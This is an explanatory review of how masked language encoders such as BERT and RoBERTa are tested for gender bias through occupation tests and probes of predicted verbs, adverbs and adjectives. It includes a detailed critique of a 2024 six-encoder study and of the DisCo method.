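# Testing encoders for gendered verbs, adverbs and adjectives beyond occupation

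## How masked language models are tested for gender and occupation

Tests of gender bias in language models check whether a model's predictions change with the gender of a person in the text. Most are occupation tests, in which a researcher gives the model a sentence about a nurse or an engineer and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she". In a lexical probe, the researcher instead fixes the gender of the subject and records which verbs, adverbs and adjectives the model predicts.

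Both tests suit encoders, language models that read a whole text at once and turn each piece of it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The best known is Google's BERT, and RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of it. Engineers use encoders to sort, search and tag text, usually out of the user's sight. According to *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026), encoders are now used to retrieve documents, filter training data for larger models and score model answers, mainly because they are cheap to run. A gender association in an encoder could therefore affect which documents a search returns without showing up in any sentence that a person reads.

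### How an encoder fills a gap

A masked language model is an encoder trained to recover missing pieces of text from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT this way on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They split the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, in which common words are single tokens and rarer words are broken into several. They then picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with the placeholder [MASK], and trained the network to predict the originals.

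Testers reuse the fill-in-the-blank exercise to test the model. Given "The nurse picked up the [MASK]", the network computes a vector for the hidden position and converts it into a score for each of the 30,000 entries in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The k most probable tokens form the top-k list, where k might be five or ten, and each word on the list is called a fill. A tester can look up the probability of a word chosen in advance, such as "she", whatever its rank, or examine the top-k list.

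Each hidden position in a masked language model holds exactly one token. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) queried BERT for facts with sentences like "Dante was born in [MASK]" and had to leave out every answer longer than one token. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) notes that the multilingual version of BERT has "Hamburg" whole in its vocabulary but splits the French "Hambourg" in two. It handled split words by putting several placeholders in a row and averaging the log probabilities of the pieces. This works for a word the tester has already chosen. It helps much less when the tester wants to see which adjectives the model predicts, because a split word can never appear whole in a one-slot list, however well it would fit. Vocabularies also differ between models, so two encoders may be choosing from different pools of words. Petroni and colleagues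 therefore restricted all their models to about 21,000 tokens that the models had in common.

### The occupation test, step by step

The tester gives the model the sentence "[MASK] is a nurse" and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" at the hidden position. The tester then does the same for "engineer", "teacher" and other jobs on a list.

The trouble is that "he" may have a head start. Some sentence frames favour it whatever job follows, a tendency known as the male default. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this with a second query that hides the job as well: "[MASK] is a [MASK]". The probability of "he" in the first slot of that sentence is the model's prior. The association between the pronoun and the job is then

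association(he, nurse) = log( P(he, with "nurse" visible) / P(he, with the job hidden) )

and the bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". A positive score means that the job word raised "he" more than it raised "she". The numbers below are invented to show the working.

| Sentence (invented probabilities) | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] is a [MASK] | 0.40 | 0.10 |
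| [MASK] is a nurse | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| [MASK] is a teacher | 0.45 | 0.30 |

For "nurse", the association with "he" is log(0.20/0.40), or −0.69 in natural logarithms, and the association with "she" is log(0.60/0.10), or 1.79. The bias score is −2.48, which is strongly female. Without the correction, "teacher" leans male, with probabilities of 0.45 for "he" and 0.30 for "she". With it, the associations are 0.12 and 1.10 and the score is −0.98, so "teacher" leans female, because the word tripled the probability of "she" and barely changed that of "he". Both readings are valid. The raw probabilities show which pronoun a system is more likely to put in the gap, while the corrected score isolates what the job word contributes.

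Later work adopted the method almost unchanged. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, ran it on 5,400 English sentences built from five templates (fixed sentences with slots), 18 words for people and 60 professions. The professions were mostly female, mostly male or evenly split in US labour statistics. When a job title had several tokens, they replaced each token with its own [MASK], so "My son is a medical records technician" became "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]". Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, applied the score to RoBERTa with the prompt "[MASK] worked as a/an [OCCUPATION]". The larger RoBERTa had the higher average score, but both sizes leaned the same way as the labour statistics for the same share of jobs.

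There are reasons to be cautious about the correction. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) showed that the probabilities a masked language model gives under different masking patterns need not form a single coherent distribution, and the prior comes from a different masking pattern than the figure it corrects. Kurita and colleagues scored the job titles of 1,000 highly paid public employees in a Maryland county, and 88.5% leaned male. They also scored several hundred adjectives for character traits, in the frame "he is" or "she is" plus the adjective, and 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative traits leaned male. These two rates are so close that the meaning of the adjectives probably had little effect on them. More likely, some of the model's male default survived the correction, so the percentages alone are close to useless as evidence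 about stereotypes of character.

The gap-filling score picks up associations that older methods missed. Kurita and colleagues compared it with a test that measures how close BERT's vectors for male and female words are to its vectors for words about careers, family, science and the arts. The gap-filling score showed significant associations in every category they tried, while the vector test showed none.

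### What the test finds now

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, ran a fairly large test with 60 occupations in 51 sentence frames, such as "[MASK] dreams of being a good [OCC]". For each job, they took the base-2 logarithm of the male word's probability divided by the female word's, and averaged it across the frames. They then averaged the absolute values of these results across the jobs. A score of zero means the two words were equally probable for every job, and each additional point means the typical ratio doubles.

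| Model | he / she | his / her |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

BERT-base's score of 1.27 means that one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other. ALBERT-large is almost neutral between "he" and "she", with a ratio of 1.2, but its ratio for "his" and "her" is nearly five, which is worse than either RoBERTa model. So even within one study, the ranking of these encoders by bias depends on which pronouns are tested.

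It is also unclear how much of any score reflects occupation. The formula doesn't correct for a model's prior preference for one pronoun, and it drops the sign, which hides the direction of the bias. A model that made "he" three times as probable as "she" for every occupation would score 1.58, about the same as RoBERTa-base, without distinguishing between jobs. Hossain and colleagues do report the familiar pattern in all the model families, with engineers and scientists on the male side and nurses and secretaries on the female side, so the scores don't come only from a default to male pronouns. A more minor problem is that one of the "his/her" frames already contains the word "his". The researchers also report that RoBERTa and ALBERT split some job words, including "engineer", into subword tokens, which makes the results for those words less certain.

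### From jobs to descriptions

Occupation is still the standard subject of gender bias tests, although attention has largely moved to generative models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reviews recent work that uses pronoun resolution, free completion of job-related prompts, translation and résumé ranking. Occupations appeal to researchers because jobs form a closed list and a government office publishes the share of women in each.

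A job title is a small part of what a text conveys about a person. If one reference letter for an engineering post calls the candidate brilliant and another letter for the same post calls the candidate pleasant, an occupation test does not measure the difference. Hossain and colleagues improved BERT-base's "he/she" score from 1.27 to 0.08 by continuing its training on news sentences that contained the tested occupations, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. The model might still describe male and female engineers in different terms, which would not affect the score.

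In the sentence frames used by Hossain and colleagues, the candidate dreams of being a "good" engineer, or is determined to be a "successful" or "renowned" one. The researchers supplied these adjectives, so the frames don't test which adjectives a model associates with each gender. A lexical probe masks the adjective and changes the pronoun, comparing "He is a [MASK] engineer" with "She is a [MASK] engineer". Hossain and colleagues did fix the pronoun and mask the job, but they looked up only occupations in the model's output.

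Adjectives are meant to show which qualities the model attaches to a person ("a [MASK] worker"). Verbs are meant to show what the person does and how much agency they have. In "She [MASK] the meeting", for example, the model might fill in "led" or "attended". Adverbs are meant to show how the person does it, such as "confidently" or "quietly". Psychologists sort much of this vocabulary along two dimensions of social judgement, agency (getting things done, leading) and communion (warmth, care for others), and researchers who use lexical probes often borrow the scheme. A 2024 study that tested six encoders on all three parts of speech is the fullest attempt so far.

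Reversing the direction of prediction makes the results harder to interpret. An occupation test compares two known words, whereas a lexical probe returns two open lists, and the lists for "he" and "she" may overlap heavily. A word that appears in both lists is a parallel pair. Researchers have to decide whether these pairs count as evidence of equal treatment, whether the words that appear in only one list matter more, and whether "caring" and "gentle" belong in the same category. Masked language models are not perfectly coherent, so their probabilities in one direction may not be mathematically consistent with those in the other.

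### Two meanings of "probing"

In this literature, "probe" also refers to a different procedure, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run text through a model, collect the vectors, and train a separate small classifier to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property.

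Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT from scratch on about 26 million words of Dutch books and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors for 60 pairs of gendered words. The classifier distinguished male from female with over 92% accuracy. They then checked which side of the classifier's boundary the vectors for job words fell on in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). Job words matched the subject's gender far more often when the pairing of job and gender was stereotypical, and general job titles tended to stay on the male side even when the sentence was explicitly about a woman.

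Belinkov's main objection to the method is that the classifier is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the model encodes the information but not whether the model uses it. The classifier may also have memorised its training words, so careful studies repeat the test with random labels to see how well it does by memorisation alone.

The lexical probes discussed here are prompts that use the model's own predictions and need no extra classifier. Belinkov's objection therefore does not apply to them, but two others do. First, they test a prediction layer that engineers normally replace when they adapt BERT to a task such as classification. Second, their results depend on wording. Petroni and colleagues found that a different template could produce more or fewer correct facts, and argued that their figures were therefore a lower limit on the model's factual knowledge. That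 argument does not extend to descriptions of people, because "She is a [MASK] worker" has no correct adjective that could show which of two templates gave the more accurate result.

Klein and colleagues' finding also bears on prompts. A lexical probe works only if the subject's gender affects the encoder's predictions at the masked position. If "she" has little effect when the next words are "is a plumber", the lists for men and women will look alike, and a tester could mistake that for fairness. Their model was small and Dutch, so it is unclear how far this applies to the English encoders.

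### Association, stereotype and harm

A gender association is any difference in a model's predictions that correlates with the gender of a word in the sentence, whatever its cause. Many associations are harmless. *Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the corrected score to medical language and noted that many conditions are more common in one sex, so a significant score need not mean an unintended bias. The researchers checked their results against published disease rates and the patients in the hospital records they used.

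A stereotype is a shared social belief about what men or women are like or should be like. Bartl and colleagues use labour statistics to try to tell whether a model that links a job to women reflects the actual workforce or a stereotype that doesn't match it. This check is sensible, but a match with the statistics does not rule out a stereotype, since people hold stereotypes about nurses partly because most nurses are women.

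Whether an association in a model causes harm depends on how someone uses the model. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses the common division between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, for instance by ranking women lower for an engineering post. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, and stereotyping is one form of it. Bartl and colleagues note that even an association that matches the workforce exactly can cause allocational harm if a hiring system relies on it. Researchers have mostly studied representational harm. When *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted papers on bias techniques, it placed dozens under stereotyping, including Kurita and colleagues' paper, and four under allocational harm.

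Association and stereotype are harder to distinguish for descriptions than for jobs. Bartl and colleagues could look up how many plumbers are women, but no statistical office counts how many women are gentle or how many men speak confidently. A lexical probe therefore needs another standard of comparison, and the candidates are people's judgements of the words and the way writers use them.

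## The 2024 study of verbs, adverbs and adjectives in six encoders

In *UnMASKed*, Parra (2024) ran an occupation test and a lexical probe on the same six encoders. The paper appeared in the student workshop of EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics. Parra concludes that all six models link jobs to gender in stereotypical ways, and that models trained on many languages do so less than models trained only on English. The figures mostly support the first conclusion, but the evidence for the second is weak.

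Parra compares three English encoders with multilingual counterparts: BERT with multilingual BERT, RoBERTa with XLM-RoBERTa, and DistilBERT with multilingual DistilBERT. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster model trained to imitate BERT. Each multilingual model covers roughly a hundred languages.

### The pronoun test

For the occupation test, Parra assembled 700 job prompts such as "[MASK] is an engineer", with 100 in each of seven fields. For every prompt, Parra added up the probabilities of three male pronouns at the hidden position, and did the same for three female ones:

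male score = P(he) + P(him) + P(his)

female score = P(she) + P(her) + P(hers)

Parra calls this sum gender-associated token confidence. Only "he" and "she" can be the subject of a sentence, so the other four pronouns should add little to it. Unlike Kurita and colleagues' score, the sum does not correct for the male default.

Parra then compared the two scores across each field with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test subtracts the female score from the male score for each prompt, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive differences to give a total, V. A very high V means that male pronouns scored higher on almost every prompt, and a very low V means that female pronouns did. Of the 42 tests (seven fields in six models), 40 showed a significant difference. The exceptions were sports in multilingual DistilBERT and service management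 in XLM-RoBERTa.

Parra measured the strength of the gender difference with Vargha and Delaney's A, the chance that a random male score is higher than a random female score, with a tie counting as half. A is 1 when every male score is higher than every female score, 0.5 when neither gender has the advantage, and 0 when every female score is higher.

| Field (the stereotype Parra assigned to it) | BERT | Multilingual BERT | DistilBERT | Multilingual DistilBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
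|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering (male) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Finance (male) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Sports (male) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Health and wellbeing (male) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Service management (female) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Art and design (female) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
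| Fashion (female) | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

All three English models lean male in every field except fashion, including two fields that Parra expected to lean female. Multilingual BERT leans male in all seven fields. The male default probably explains much of this, but it can't explain the order of the fields. Fashion has the lowest value in every model, and science and engineering is always at or near the top. This order is the paper's best evidence of occupational stereotypes.

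A is easy to misread as the size of a bias. A model that gave "he" 0.40 and "she" 0.30 for every job in a field would score 1, and so would a model that gave them 0.95 and 0.02. A score of 0.5 can be even more misleading. Suppose a field has two prompts, one about a doctor and one about a nurse, and the model's male and female scores are 0.90 and 0.05 for the doctor and 0.05 and 0.90 for the nurse. If each male score is compared with each female score, the male score is higher once, the female score is higher once and two comparisons are ties, so A is 0.5. This model would strongly stereotype both jobs, yet its score would be what Parra calls the "ideal scenario".

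### Checking the figures

The number of prompts doesn't match the statistics, which fit 60 prompts better than 100. With n prompts the ranks run from 1 to n, so V can be at most n(n + 1)/2, which is 5,050 for 100 prompts and 1,830 for 60. Five of the 42 tests give V = 1,830 exactly and none gives more, although male pronouns were favoured on almost every prompt in several of them. The p-values also fit 60. Parra reports p = 0.47 for V = 818. With 60 prompts, chance alone would give a V of about 915, with a standard deviation of 136, so 818 is well within the normal range. With 100 prompts the expected value would be 2,525 and 818 would be almost six standard deviations below it, so p would be close to zero.

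The test discards prompts on which the two scores are exactly equal, but two sums of probabilities almost never are, so ties are very unlikely to account for 40 prompts in every field of every model. The published results therefore almost certainly come from 60 prompts per field, or 420 in all. The large differences remain significant at that size, but a reader can't tell which prompts produced them.

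Two of Parra's descriptions of the results contradict the numbers. Parra describes multilingual DistilBERT's result for health and wellbeing (A = 0.37) as a small effect favouring men, but values under 0.5 favour women, and V for the same test (543) is also on the female side. Parra also lists art and design among the fields where multilingual BERT followed the male stereotype, despite assigning that field a female stereotype a few pages earlier.

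The choice of stereotypes is disputable. Parra treats health and wellbeing as stereotypically male, although nurses are the standard example of a female stereotype in this literature. If the field counted as female, the male lean in five of the six models would go against the stereotype. This would weaken the claim that all models follow stereotypes, but it would not affect the comparison of English and multilingual models, which uses only the distance from 0.5.

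The paper contains two harmless errors. The formula for that distance has V where it should have A, and an appendix gives BERT's distance for sports as 0.41 instead of 0.44 (0.94 minus 0.5). The main comparison uses 0.44.

Capital letters are a potentially larger problem. The pronouns on Parra's list are all in lower case, but in a prompt like "[MASK] is an engineer" the hidden word opens the sentence. RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual DistilBERT have separate tokens for "He" and "he", and would normally put most of the probability on "He". The common English versions of BERT and DistilBERT avoid this problem because they convert everything to lower case. Parra does not state which versions of the models the experiment used or how the code treated capitals. If it looked up only the listed forms, the scores for the case-sensitive models would reflect only a small share of the probability,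 and part of the contrast between English and multilingual models would come from capitalization.

### The lexical probe

The second part of the study has 60 prompts, ten for each combination of gender and part of speech. The missing word is a verb in "He [MASK] the meeting" and an adjective in "She is a [MASK] teacher". Parra took each model's five most probable fills for each prompt, 300 per model and 1,800 in total, and discarded any that were the wrong part of speech. Parra does not report how many were discarded.

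Parra then compared how strongly the models predicted the same words after "he" and after "she". These are some of the clearer results.

| Word | Leans male | Leans female | Roughly even |
|---|---|---|---|
| successfully | BERT, RoBERTa | | Multilingual BERT |
| successful | BERT (slightly), DistilBERT | | Multilingual BERT |
| led, leads | BERT, RoBERTa | | Multilingual BERT |
| edited | BERT | | Multilingual BERT |
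| attended, attends | | RoBERTa, multilingual DistilBERT | DistilBERT |
| brilliant | XLM-RoBERTa | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |

The verbs fit the stereotype of male agency fairly well. RoBERTa associates "leads" with men and "attends" with women, and in BERT "led" is twice as probable for men as for women. BERT also associates "wrote" with men, and RoBERTa associates "remembers" with women. Among the adverbs, RoBERTa associates "aggressively" more with men, and DistilBERT does the same with "angrily".

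The adjectives are much less consistent. "Brilliant" leans female in RoBERTa, male in XLM-RoBERTa and neither way in DistilBERT, so a researcher could report a stereotype, its opposite or no difference depending on the model they chose. DistilBERT has a male lean for "gifted" but none for "talented" or "skilled", which mean nearly the same thing. In RoBERTa, "great" leans male even though "brilliant" leans female. It is hard to think of one belief about men and women that would explain all these results.

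Some of the words don't describe a person's qualities. Parra reads multilingual DistilBERT's male lean for "mechanical" as a possible stereotype, but in a prompt such as "She is a [MASK] engineer", the word gives the branch of engineering, so the result belongs with the occupation test. Parra's discussion of adverbs also covers the pronouns "himself" and "herself". English grammar ties each of them to the gender of the subject, so a difference between them is weak evidence of anything else.

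The frames also limit which words the models can predict. After "She is a", the next word has to begin with a consonant sound, which rules out "ambitious", "assertive" and "emotional", three words that a test of agency and communion should include. The single hidden position also excludes longer words that the tokenizer splits.

The larger problem is that the paper reports no significance test for any of these words, as some later completion experiments do, and doesn't give the underlying counts or probabilities. Parra refers to a word's "probability" in some places and to its "prediction frequency" or "prediction rate" in others. "Double" could be a solid result if it compares average probabilities over ten prompts, but if it compares how often a word made the top five, it could mean that the word did so for two prompts rather than one.

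### Words that appear in both lists

Parra based the comparison on parallel pairs. If "beautiful" is among the top five fills for both "He is a [MASK] worker" and "She is a [MASK] worker", that counts as one pair. The paper reports each model's total and the percentage for each part of speech, so the counts can be calculated. BERT's 77 pairs, for example, were 19.5% adverbs, 51.9% adjectives and 28.6% verbs, or 15, 40 and 22 pairs. Ten prompts with five fills each allow at most 50 pairs per part of speech.

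| Model | Adverbs (of 50) | Adjectives (of 50) | Verbs (of 50) | Total (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15 | 40 | 22 | 77 |
| Multilingual BERT | 11 | 29 | 21 | 61 |
| DistilBERT | 9 | 31 | 20 | 60 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 19 | 9 | 12 | 40 |
| RoBERTa | 29 | 33 | 14 | 76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0 | 17 | 20 | 37 |

Four out of five of BERT's adjectives were the same for "he" and "she", differing at most in order or probability. This is arguably the most informative result of the lexical probe, but Parra doesn't discuss it. DistilBERT and RoBERTa also kept more than 60% of their adjectives when the pronoun changed. A likely reason is that the noun has more influence than the pronoun, because writers put much the same adjectives before "teacher" or "artist" for both sexes. The encoder may also give the pronoun too little weight, as Klein and colleagues' Dutch results suggest.

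The lower counts for verbs and adverbs may not reflect larger gender differences. A fill can fail to form a pair because the model produced it for only one gender or because Parra discarded it as the wrong part of speech. BERT's 35 missing adverb pairs could be mostly gendered adverbs or mostly nouns and punctuation marks. XLM-RoBERTa gave no usable adverbs for either gender, so its lack of adverb pairs isn't a sign of extreme bias.

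A more serious drawback of comparing only the shared words is that it excludes every word a model predicted for one gender alone. If a model completed "He [MASK] a company" with "founded" and "She [MASK] a company" with "joined", and neither word appeared in the other list, neither would form a parallel pair. The analysis would leave both words out, although most people would call that difference the most telling result in the experiment.

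Most of the leaning words that Parra reports lean male, which hints that the comparison of parallel pairs left out words the model favors after "she". A general preference for "he" can't raise every word at once, as it can in the pronoun test, because the probabilities of all possible fills after either pronoun must add up to one. If the shared words are on average more probable after "he", the model must be giving more of its probability after "she" to words outside the comparison. Parra noticed that a word often appeared in both lists but several places lower in one of them, and suggested that the training data contain more male contexts. The predictions after "she" could also be spread over a wider range of words. The published figures aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

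A better analysis would also report the words exclusive to each gender, with their probabilities. The probabilities matter because the cutoff at five words is arbitrary. A word in fifth place for "he" and sixth place for "she" would count as exclusively male even if the two probabilities were almost identical.

### Are multilingual encoders less biased?

Parra's claim that multilingual models are less biased comes mainly from the pronoun test. For each field, Parra measured how far A was from 0.5 in the English model and in its multilingual counterpart. The multilingual model was closer to 0.5 in 14 of the 21 comparisons and further away in six, with one tie. The split was four to three for BERT, five to two for DistilBERT and five to one for RoBERTa. If either model were equally likely to be closer, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, and the 21 comparisons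 are not independent, since they reuse three pairs of models and the same prompts.

The average distance from 0.5 falls from 0.35 in DistilBERT to 0.17 in its multilingual version, and from 0.34 in RoBERTa to 0.23 in XLM-RoBERTa. The drop is smaller for BERT, from 0.40 to 0.36.

Even so, the male default may have shrunk in these models rather than the stereotypes. Multilingual DistilBERT has lower values than DistilBERT in all seven fields, which brings the very male fields closer to 0.5 and pushes fashion and art further towards the female end. The order of the fields hardly changes. The gap between science and fashion grows from 0.70 in RoBERTa to 0.78 in XLM-RoBERTa. It is much smaller in multilingual BERT than in BERT (0.32 against 0.84), but only because multilingual BERT leans male even for fashion. A weaker male default is an improvement for a system that fills in pronouns, but it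 does not mean that the system has weaker stereotypes about jobs.

The parallel pairs are, if anything, evidence against the claim. All three multilingual models had fewer pairs than their English counterparts, either because their fills for men and women differed more or because fewer of their fills were usable. Neither would be a reason to prefer the multilingual models. In the comparisons of individual words, multilingual BERT was more balanced than the English BERT for "successfully", "led" and "edited", but less balanced for "beautiful".

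Parra suggests that multilingual models benefit from a wider range of languages and cultures in their training text. The experiment can't isolate this effect because the models differ in many other ways. Google trained the English BERT on books and Wikipedia, whereas it trained multilingual BERT on Wikipedia in 104 languages, according to *Multilingual LAMA*. If BERT learned to associate men with leading from the books, then leaving them out would weaken that association even without adding other languages.

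Another explanation, with more direct evidence behind it, is that multilingual encoders are worse at predicting missing English words. In *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?*, Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues (2019) hid 15% of the words in ordinary sentences and asked each model to restore them. The English BERT got 45.9% of the tokens right and multilingual BERT got 33.9%. Some of that difference may come from capital letters, which only the multilingual version had to reproduce. But the researchers also read a sample of the predictions and judged that 88% of the English model's suited their sentences, against 72% of the multilingual model's. The multilingual model more often repeated a nearby word or produced gibberish. It was no worse on a grammatical test of its English vectors, so the weakness seems to lie in its predictions, which are what a lexical probe measures.

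Models that predict English words less well usually reproduce English stereotypes less well too. *StereoSet* (2020), a benchmark that scores models on both stereotypes and general language ability, found a strong correlation between the two scores, and *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) found more stereotyping in larger models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports stereotype scores for ten models ranging from 0.521 to 0.552 in English and from 0.510 to 0.521 in other languages. Most models perform best in English, so one would expect this gap if the scores partly measured language skill.

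España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, studied associations that nobody wants to remove. People nearly everywhere find flowers more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. They measured whether the vectors for these words reflected the same preferences in 16 embedding models and nine languages. The associations tended to be weaker in multilingual models, and in some languages insects were closer than flowers to pleasant words. When they trained simpler word vectors on equal amounts of similar text, the weakening was mostly too small to be statistically significant, so multilingual training may not be the whole cause. The result still complicates Parra's reading, because a weak association between men and leadership is poor evidence of fairness if the model also only weakly associates flowers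 with pleasantness.

Later comparisons of existing models give mixed answers, which often change with the measure. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (Galea and Borg, 2025) scored the English BERT and multilingual BERT on two common tests, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no preference. BERT scored 60.5 and multilingual BERT 52.5. On SEAT, which compares sentence vectors, multilingual BERT appeared much more biased, scoring 1.03 against BERT's 0.62. The CrowS-Pairs result agrees with Parra's, but a model that chose between the sentences at random would also score about 50.

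*How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023) also supports Parra. It translated StereoSet into four languages and found the strongest bias in English monolingual models. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) covered 24 languages and found that monolingual models reflect human biases more closely than multilingual ones, though its vector-based measure was inconsistent. By contrast, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that multilingual models have the same social biases as English ones. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) reports a counterexample in a system that matches images to text, where replacing the English text encoder with a multilingual one based on XLM-RoBERTa raised the gender skew for crime-related words from 0.23 to 0.88.

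The source of the test sentences can matter as much as the model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found no notable difference between monolingual and multilingual versions of a model on sentences translated from an English benchmark. But on statements collected from the German community itself, the German BERT was much more biased than multilingual BERT. The paper suggests that the German model had learned local stereotypes more thoroughly. The same could be true of the English BERT in Parra's study, in which case its higher scores would partly reflect how much more it had learned about English-speaking culture.

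In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) trained their own BERT models to isolate the effect of multilingual training. They trained the models on Wikipedia in five languages, separately and together, then adapted them to classify sentences as positive or negative. They measured how much the classification varied when they changed the group mentioned in a sentence. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect. For example, the variation for sentences about women of different races fell from 0.079 to 0.063 in English but rose from 0.121 to 0.131 in Italian. Adapting an existing multilingual model on data from several languages at once usually increased the variation. The study provides little evidence about gender, for which it had only 54 test sentences and found no significant difference.

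In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) cite that work as evidence that multilingual pretraining typically reduces bias, which is more than Levy and colleagues found. Their own experiment is better evidence for this. They trained five monolingual models and one multilingual model, all text generators with about 2.7 billion parameters, on 52 billion tokens each. The multilingual model was less biased than the monolingual models in all five languages, both on CrowS-Pairs and on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups.

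With equal totals of training text, the multilingual model got only a fifth as much English as the English model, and was weaker as a result. On the English part of Belebele, a four-choice reading test, it got 27.0% right, barely better than guessing, compared with 31.7% for the English model. On BBQ, it did much better on questions where the right answer was that the text doesn't say, and worse on questions where the text gave the answer. Nie and colleagues describe it as more conservative, but it may have avoided some stereotyped answers just because it was less able to use the text. A fairer comparison would train both models on the same amount of English and check that they fill ordinary gaps equally well before comparing what they predict for "he" and "she".

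## Completion experiments that test and classify the predicted words

Parra compared only the words that a model predicted for both "he" and "she". Other researchers kept all the predicted words and either tested each one for a link with gender or sorted them into categories such as appearance and behaviour. They also used far more subjects than Parra's two pronouns, in one case the names of 250,000 politicians.

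### DisCo: letting the model choose the words

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents DisCo (Discovery of Correlations), a method designed to automate the spot check in which an engineer types a few sentences about men and women and reads the completions. DisCo accepts any word in the model's vocabulary as a completion, so it can find associations that nobody thought to test.

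DisCo uses 14 templates with a slot for a person and a blank for the model to fill, such as "[PERSON] likes to [BLANK]". One version fills the first slot with American first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time, and the other uses gendered nouns such as "the poetess". DisCo takes the model's three most probable words for each sentence and uses a chi-squared test to compare how often each word comes up for male and for female subjects. Testing many words produces some false alarms, so DisCo applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. A model's score is the average number of words per template that differ significantly between male and female subjects after this correction.

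| Model | Score with names | Score with nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| BERT-small | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT-medium | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT-base | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| BERT-large | 3.4 | 1.0 |

A score of 1.0 means 14 gendered words across the 14 templates, and 3.7 means about 52. ALBERT-large had no gendered words with nouns but about 43 with names, so a tester who used only the nouns would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

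The higher scores for names don't necessarily mean that names carry stronger gender associations. A longer list of subjects makes smaller differences significant, so the scores depend partly on the length of each list. Names also hint at age, ethnicity and class, and a noun like "the poetess" has a meaning beyond gender that affects what the person might like to do.

Webster and colleagues tested whether the scores were due to chance by putting the names and nouns into random groups and running the test again. The score was then 0.0 or 0.1, which is at most two words across all the templates, so chance can't explain scores of 3 or 4. The control is less informative about the cause, because male and female names may also differ in how common they are or in how the tokenizer splits them, and random grouping removes those differences along with the gender difference.

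The templates limit what DisCo can find. Only "[PERSON] is [BLANK]" suits an adjective. Four templates take a verb, but all four are versions of "likes to", and the other nine take nouns, mainly school subjects and interests. So the words that Webster and colleagues single out are the subjects "art" and "music" and the activities "play", "cook" and "read". They don't state which gender each word went with. Associations with hobbies and studies reveal little about whether an encoder describes women as gentle or men as decisive. A verb such as "cook" can also count four times, once for each version of basically the same sentence.

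### How large a difference has to be

The chi-squared test is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose a tester has ten prompts for each gender, as Parra did for each part of speech, and a word makes the list for seven of the "he" prompts and three of the "she" prompts. If gender made no difference, one would expect five of each. The test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for the prompts with the word and the prompts without it:

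(7 − 5)²/5 + (3 − 5)²/5 + (3 − 5)²/5 + (7 − 5)²/5 = 3.2

Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the word misses the usual threshold. A split of eight to two gives 7.2 and p = 0.007, which would be convincing for a word chosen in advance. But with an open slot, the tester might have 50 words to check. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.05/50, or 0.001, and the p-value for eight to two is above it.

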